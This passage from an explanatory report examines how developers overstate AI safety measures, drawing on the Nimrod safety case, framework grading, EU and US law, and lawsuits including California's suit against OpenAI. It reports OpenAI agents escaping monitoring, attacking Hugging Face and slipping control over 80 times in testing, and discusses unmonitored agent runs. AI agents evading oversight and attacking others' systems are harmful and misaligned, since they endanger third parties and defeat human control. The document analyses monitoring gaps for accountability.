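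The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry and devoted much of it to the aircraft's safety case.

#### What the safety case was for

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case, which was meant to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

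When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, which a training company has reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, so together they made up less than 70 per cent of the hazards. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both. For many of the unfinished hazards, BAE Systems had offered only a vague recommendation of further work.

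#### Who accepted it

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unfinished. The ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent checker, signed it off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

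The status labels "Open" and "Unclassified" were accurate, and anyone who read the reports could have found them. The crew was still not protected, because BAE Systems left the labels out of its account of the work and the people who had to approve the work relied on that account. The same failure could happen at Wexcombe if its board saw the words "safety case complete" on a slide and never opened the status table.

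#### What it got wrong

The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft. According to the Military Aviation Authority, one was that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started, which had neither. The regulator notes that the claim could also have discouraged people from thinking further about fire, since they believed the system would put it out.

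The safety case also wrongly stated that the hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout a flight and could have corrected the mistake at once, but Haddon-Cave found that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

The safety case also put the likelihood of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, supposedly based on service data. In 1988, the RAF had recorded about 30 such leaks a year. At the stated rate, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying all year without landing. The rate may have applied to each coupling rather than each aircraft, but even with 100 couplings per aircraft, 34 aircraft would have had to stay in the air all year. Someone with the leak records could have found this error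 in a few minutes.

#### What the Review concluded

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that with proper skill and care, the people responsible would have found the fire risks and the RAF would not have lost XV230. He held BAE Systems and the project team substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case, and partly blamed QinetiQ. He also criticised years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had distracted people from safety. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

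The Review attributes much of the failure to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were only documenting what they already knew.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them invaluable when used properly. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not assume safety.

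### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages such assumptions. She advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were suggesting safety cases as the remedy. She recalled in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, that she read everything she could find about them and then wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a paper against a safety-case regime for the United States.

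The first argument on her list is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret unclear evidence as support. The writer of a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and then looks for support. If Wexcombe asks an engineer to show that the monitor alerts staff, the engineer will collect alerts that reached them. If Wexcombe instead asked how an agent could act without causing an alert, the same engineer would soon think of the evaluation runs. The bias can also affect the regulator. Another participant in the 2014 discussion summarised Leveson's concern as being that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should be trying to prove them wrong.

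Wilkinson, a specialist in safety cases, thought that Leveson had given useful reminders of their limits but had not shown that they don't work (*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). Wilkinson also thought she gave the Nimrod too much space compared with researchers who report benefits. Wilkinson agreed that rigorous evidence is lacking on whether safety cases work, and pointed out that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

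Another reply is that the bias is no worse with safety cases than without them. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in the 2014 discussion why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* describes companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment both in civil aviation, which certifies aircraft by another route, and under safety-case rules. It reports no systematic difference in how assessors approached them. This is one person's experience, and it concerns the assessors more than the writers. If correct, it would suggest that abandoning safety cases wouldn't remove the bias.

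Other researchers accept more of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

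Even if developers cannot remove the bias, they can organise the work to counter it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good case also examines why a system may be unsafe. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended changing the top claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled" and adding a list of places where controls still need work. A planned measure fits on that list, whereas someone arguing that "the system is safe" has a reason to leave it out.

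Wexcombe could also ask a second team to write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. Its top claim might be "An agent can break into another company's systems without anyone at Wexcombe noticing", and its first piece of evidence would be the 160 unmonitored high-risk runs. The second team would have its own bias, towards finding danger, but the board could compare the two documents. This works only if the second team does its job, unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, who didn't read the reports.

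### What outside graders can see

Researchers outside AI companies can rarely inspect a safety measure, but they can grade what companies write about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed such assessment described here, scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies can dispute individual judgements.

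Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 51 per cent. Companies could therefore improve greatly by copying each other, but they would still be far below the standard that the researchers took from older industries.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
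|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Some faults the study found make evidence inflation hard to detect. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so no later event could show that they had broken their word. They also tend to commit to "developing" safety measures without specifying them, which a company could do for years without putting any into operation. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, the frameworks mostly describe open research directions. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions, and Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders could not easily distinguish reasonable adaptation from backsliding without a log of changes and the reasons for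 them.

The scores measure written commitments, not whether the measures are operating. Stelling and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, and add that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could raise its score by publishing a better framework while its monitors stayed off, or run excellent monitors and score badly because it wrote little about them. "Anthropic scored highest in an independent assessment of AI safety" would therefore inflate the evidence. An accurate version would be "Anthropic's written framework scored highest of 12, with 34 per cent", with a date added because Anthropic rewrote its framework after the study.

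### Innocent explanations

A low score or an inflated sentence does not prove bad faith. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for a field much younger than the industries from which they drew their criteria. Several ordinary pressures can also lead people to overstate evidence unintentionally.

AI companies change their systems quickly. OpenAI's monitoring and isolation changed repeatedly between August and November 2026, sometimes within weeks. A writer who starts a report in August may describe a measure as operating because engineers expect to switch it on before publication. If they miss the date and nobody tells the writer, the published sentence is wrong. A report can also understate a measure's protection if the company extends the measure after the writer has finished.

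Secrecy can have a similar effect. Suppose Wexcombe's security team forbids any mention of the unmonitored evaluation runs, and the writer replaces "240 of 400 high-risk workloads" with "broad coverage". The writer has followed a reasonable instruction, but "broad coverage" sounds better than the figure it replaced. The phrase "less than two thirds" in Larkmoor's public version does not have this problem.

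Information in large organisations also passes through many people. An engineer writes that a prototype flagged 47 of 50 stored requests. A manager shortens this to "the classifier catches 94 per cent of harmful requests", and the communications team turns it into "W-2 blocks 94 per cent of misuse". The manager and the communications team each make a small change to a sentence they believe, and nobody sees both the first version and the last. Wexcombe could prevent this by having the engineer approve the final wording.

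A reader usually can't tell which explanation is right, but doesn't need to know to correct the label. The explanation matters more when the reader is deciding how far to trust the company's other claims. A company that promptly publishes a correction has given some evidence that its mistake was honest.

#### Whether strict labels discourage disclosure

Strict labels could lead companies to publish less. If Wexcombe writes "partially implemented, 60 per cent of high-risk workloads", journalists can report that 40 per cent have no monitor. A competitor that writes only "we monitor our models" gives them no such figure. Similarly, outsiders can list Anthropic's delays and dropped goals because its public roadmap included the original dates, while a company without one avoids that criticism.

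A developer's incentive to publish depends on what readers assume when it doesn't. Suppose three developers monitor 90, 60 and 20 per cent of their high-risk workloads, and none of them publishes a figure. A reader who knows only that the average is about 57 per cent will assume that figure for each. The first developer can improve its reputation by publishing its figure. The reader's estimate for the other two then falls to 40 per cent, so the second gains by publishing too. Only the worst developer still benefits from silence, though readers can now infer its position.

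This works only if readers notice missing figures, count them against the developer and can trust the figures that others publish. But readers often overlook missing figures and criticise the company that disclosed a weakness. Graders and regulators can help by giving credit for disclosed gaps but not for unsupported claims. Confidential reports to regulators would also let companies disclose a weakness without making it public.

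### A reading check

Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recommended countering assumptions with questions such as "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" The check below puts such questions in order. An outside reader can often answer questions 1 and 5 from the text alone, but answering the others usually requires more documents or access to the system. If the developer doesn't provide an answer, the reader should record "not stated" rather than guess.

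A passage in the Nimrod safety case is suitable for trying this, because investigators later established the facts. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the passage said that the hot-air ducting, including the pipe that started the fire, was insulated, so its surface would be cooler than the air inside. This implied that the insulation would stop the ducting from igniting fuel.

1. What is the measure, and does the writer claim that it operates now? The measure is insulation, and "was insulated" means that someone had already fitted it. The claimed label is "implemented".
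2. What does it cover? The passage suggests all of the ducting. In reality, some parts had no insulation and there were gaps elsewhere, so the correct label was "partially implemented". A reader could have asked for a list of the uninsulated parts.
3. Which date and version does the claim describe? The passage gives no date and fits the aircraft's design better than its condition. XV230 had entered service in 1969, and some of the Nimrod's insulation was in poor condition. The reader should have asked for a recent inspection.
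4. What is the evidence, and has the writer already used it elsewhere? A design drawing would show only what the builders should have fitted. An inspection record with photographs would show what was there. If the writer cited the same drawing for several hazards, it would still be one piece of evidence.
5. Does the evidence support the conclusion? Even perfect insulation would not have made this argument sound. The air in the pipe could reach about 400 degrees, so a surface at 350 degrees would be cooler than the air, as the passage says. Jet fuel can ignite well below 350 degrees. The writer needed to compare the surface with the temperature at which fuel ignites.
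6. Has the wording or the goal changed since an earlier version? The status of H73 went from "Open" and "Unclassified" to "Tolerable". A reader should have asked what engineers had changed on the aircraft in between. The Review found that the project team had settled the outstanding risks on a "manifestly inadequate" basis.
7. If the measure gets only the label that its evidence supports, does the safety conclusion still hold? The insulation was partial and could not be relied on to prevent ignition. The fire suppression system that should have provided a second protection did not exist. Without those two measures, the safety case gave no good reason to think that leaking fuel would not catch fire.

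## What the law requires and punishes

Several laws apply to inflated claims about safety measures. They differ in which companies they bind, which statements they cover and whether an honest mistake is a defence. Some also specify what a developer must write about its measures.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may also show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

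Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing creates no new penalties, because the duties and fines come from the Act. But the Commission then knows which standard to check the company against, and can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

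The safety chapter calls for two main documents. One is the company's safety framework, which under Measure 1.1 must contain a high-level description of "implemented and planned processes and measures" for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. METR (2025) interprets this as a description of how the company will comply with Commitments 2 to 6, which range from identifying risks to securing the model against theft.

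This wording lets a company describe measures that don't exist yet, which is reasonable in a document about its general approach. But the sentence doesn't require the company to mark which measures are implemented and which are planned. Wexcombe could list refusal training, the monitor and network isolation in one paragraph, without labels, and still have described "implemented and planned" measures. It would have to add the labels voluntarily to avoid misleading anyone.

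To satisfy the rest of the chapter, signatories must also do more than describe a plan. Measure 5.1, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits them to implementing appropriate safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". This includes the time before release, so a company must have safeguards during its own risky training runs and evaluations, not only safeguards that protect customers. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their mitigations work once they are in place.

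The other document is a model report, which covers a single model and separates current measures from planned ones more clearly. The company describes the safety mitigations it has implemented and their limitations, and separately describes any new mitigations it intends to add to versions of the model over the next six months. It also explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For W-2, network isolation would belong only among the intended mitigations, and the gaps in the monitor's coverage among the limitations.

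The company sends both documents to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. An inflated label could therefore mislead the regulator without outsiders being able to notice. The Act allows fines for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to the Commission's formal requests for information. A true answer about coverage could still be incomplete. If the Commission asked which of Wexcombe's agents had a monitor, the answer "our coding agents" would leave out the evaluation runs and customers' agents that have none.

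### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature passed it as SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, and it is usually called SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

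A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations and secures its models. The developer must also implement and comply with the framework, so it may break the law if its staff ignore one of the framework's rules.

The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. For large developers, the report includes the results of risk assessments, the involvement of any outside evaluators and the steps taken to fulfil the framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a system card containing this information is enough. Large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A gap in a company's monitoring of its own agents would be most relevant to this assessment.

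#### False and misleading statements

The law bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework.

The first part is narrow because the Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If Wexcombe falsely claimed that its monitor stops agents from deleting a customer's files, the claim might be unrelated to a catastrophe on that scale. The second part could still apply if Wexcombe were a large developer and its framework included the monitor.

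Neither part applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", in the wording quoted by *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The statement must meet both conditions, so sincerity is not enough. Suppose Wexcombe's framework promises network isolation, and the company publishes the false sentence "Network isolation protects W-2."

| What happened at Wexcombe (invented examples) | Good faith | Reasonable | Does the exception apply? |
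|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer confirmed in writing that isolation was on and the settings agreed, but a hidden fault let connections through | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The writer copied the sentence from the design document and asked nobody | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| The writer knew that isolation was only planned | No | No | No |

These are predictions, since a court would decide what was reasonable. Records would help the company in the first case, especially settings and test results from before publication. An as-of date would also help, because an undated sentence could become false while still on the company's website.

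#### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework or report, making a prohibited false statement, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must obey the first part of the false-statement rule, but the Act's penalty section does not cover them.

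Legislators reduced the maximum penalty in the bill from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times more. A finding that the company had lied about safety might harm it more, through lost trust, than the penalty would.

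Without the exception, a company might publish as little as possible for fear of being penalized for an honest mistake. But the exception also makes false statements harder to punish, since an outsider who can show that a monitor was off may not know what whoever wrote the statement believed or whom they asked.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and will require large frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices. The state's Attorney General will be able to sue them for missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer repeated a false claim about its monitoring in four system cards, and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum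 penalty would be $10 million in New York and $4 million in California.

California requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. An audit could change the finding on a measure from "not checked" to "confirmed" or "contradicted", provided the auditor can inspect the systems and not just documents about them. Developers should start keeping operating records well before the first audit, because they cannot recreate missing logs later.

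### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several releases in 2026. OpenAI denies this. The disputes are about what OpenAI's own policies required.

The first allegation, made in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the launch as the company's first to be treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it activated the associated safeguards as a precaution.

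The Midas Project alleged that required safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model, such as deception or sabotage, were missing. OpenAI answered that its framework required these only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. OpenAI believed, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, that the model lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

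The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the safeguards were required. In a security plan that uses OSCAL's labels, OpenAI would mark them "not applicable", while the Midas Project would say a required control was absent. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by stating the condition clearly in its framework before the release. OpenAI's position also depends on the autonomy tests, and indirect tests can miss an ability.

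In Fortune, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported another allegation that the Midas Project made in September, about OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the Fortune report, explains that OpenAI was supposed to assess each new model for four risks and give each risk a level from one to three. The risks are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

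OpenAI replied that it complies with California law and publishes its results in system cards and frameworks. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach. It says the governance framework explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control separately.

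If the levels are missing from the system cards, OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them there, relied on the Preparedness Framework instead, or not done the assessment at all. The legal consequences differ because SB 53 requires a company both to follow its framework and to publish summaries of the assessments made under it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies are free to set their own rules but must then follow them. That requirement also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

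Both accusations remain unproven. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. When he sued OpenAI in November, the heading of his complaint cited other laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

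The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments, and promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental testing. It alleges that these statements misled the public because OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections during training and experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

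Much of this is an allegation about what the safeguards covered. The state accepts that OpenAI tries to reduce risks by putting safeguards on its released models, but says the public also received assurances about testing. The exact wording of those assurances will therefore matter, because a test without a monitor would contradict "we monitor all testing" but not "we monitor our deployed models."

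| Point in the complaint | Present standing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring had gaps before the attack | OpenAI has acknowledged gaps |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to the Attorney General's Office |
| OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and test environments were misleading | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
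| OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance | Alleged; no court has ruled |

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But that admission does not establish that OpenAI had told the public otherwise. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure of 80 refers to cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

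OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The new safeguards may reduce future risk, but they don't show whether OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate when it made them.

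The Unfair Competition Law may suit this dispute better than SB 53. To prove a practice fraudulent under it, the state generally has to show that the practice was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the statements don't have to concern a catastrophe or a published framework.

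The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted three misleading posts as three violations, each defendant would owe at most $7,500. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who read the posts, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

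### Two cases from cybersecurity

Few courts have decided whether an AI developer misstated the status of its safety measures. US authorities have brought similar cases about computer security, where companies have made claims about their safeguards for much longer.

#### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP is a defence contractor in Massachusetts. Under its contracts with the US military, it had to implement the security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers. Contractors report their progress to the Department of Defense as a score.

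A contractor that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. It loses five, three or one points for each requirement it has not implemented, depending on how much the gap endangers the information, and the lowest possible score is −203. Planned measures generally earn no points. Partly implemented measures also earn none, except on two requirements that allow partial credit, one for encryption and one for logging in with more than one proof of identity. The department has only "low" confidence in a score based on a contractor's own assessment.

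| Situation | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements implemented | 0 | 110 |
| MORSECORP's own report, January 2021 | 6 | 104 |
| Outside consultant's assessment, July 2022 | 252 | −142 |
| Lowest possible score | 313 | −203 |

No requirement is worth more than five points, so a score of −142 means that at least 51 were not fully implemented. MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until June 2023, eleven months after it heard from the consultant and three months after the government subpoenaed it.

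In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The company admitted the facts about its scores and its incomplete security measures. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the company had broken the law.

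The case shows that reporting a false implementation status can be costly even without evidence that anyone stole data, and that leaving a claim in place after learning it is wrong is dangerous. If Larkmoor told Wexcombe that the monitor was absent from evaluation runs, Wexcombe could no longer claim that it had reasonably believed otherwise and should correct its report promptly.

The comparison has limits because MORSECORP had a contract that listed the measures, a standard method for scoring them and a paying customer, while most public statements about AI safety are made without any of these. The False Claims Act would matter to an AI developer mainly if the developer sold a model to the federal government under a contract that required certain protections, then falsely claimed to have them when it asked for payment.

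#### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates and used it to enter the networks of government agencies and companies. The US government linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

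Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which said the company used strong passwords and limited employees' access to systems. The SEC alleged that internal documents showed serious, long-standing failures in both areas.

In July 2024, federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to continue. He found that the SEC had adequately alleged that the statements on passwords and access were misleading. A judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true, so he did not decide whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. The Security Statement could support a fraud claim even though SolarWinds had written it for customers, because investors could read it too.

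He dismissed the claims about more general assurances in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. Courts call such language "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also dismissed the claims about the company's warnings to investors. The claims about its first reports of the attack failed because those claims relied on hindsight.

In November 2025 the SEC and the defendants agreed to end the remaining case. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

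The 2024 ruling is more informative for AI developers than the dismissal. A system card or a post about monitoring could support a fraud claim if it misled investors about something important to them, even if the developer wrote it for customers or researchers. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and the SEC would still have to prove its case.

The ruling also illustrates why a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might prefer vague statements, although readers can learn nothing from them. "We take monitoring seriously" is probably too vague to support a fraud claim, whereas "our monitor covers every agent" could support one if it were false. Vagueness may also be a problem for California with some of the statements it attributes to OpenAI, since a court could find "robust monitoring" too vague but "constant oversight" specific enough to be false. SB 53 reduces the advantage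 of being vague by requiring large developers to publish a framework and report the steps they took to follow it, but they can still choose how specific the framework is.
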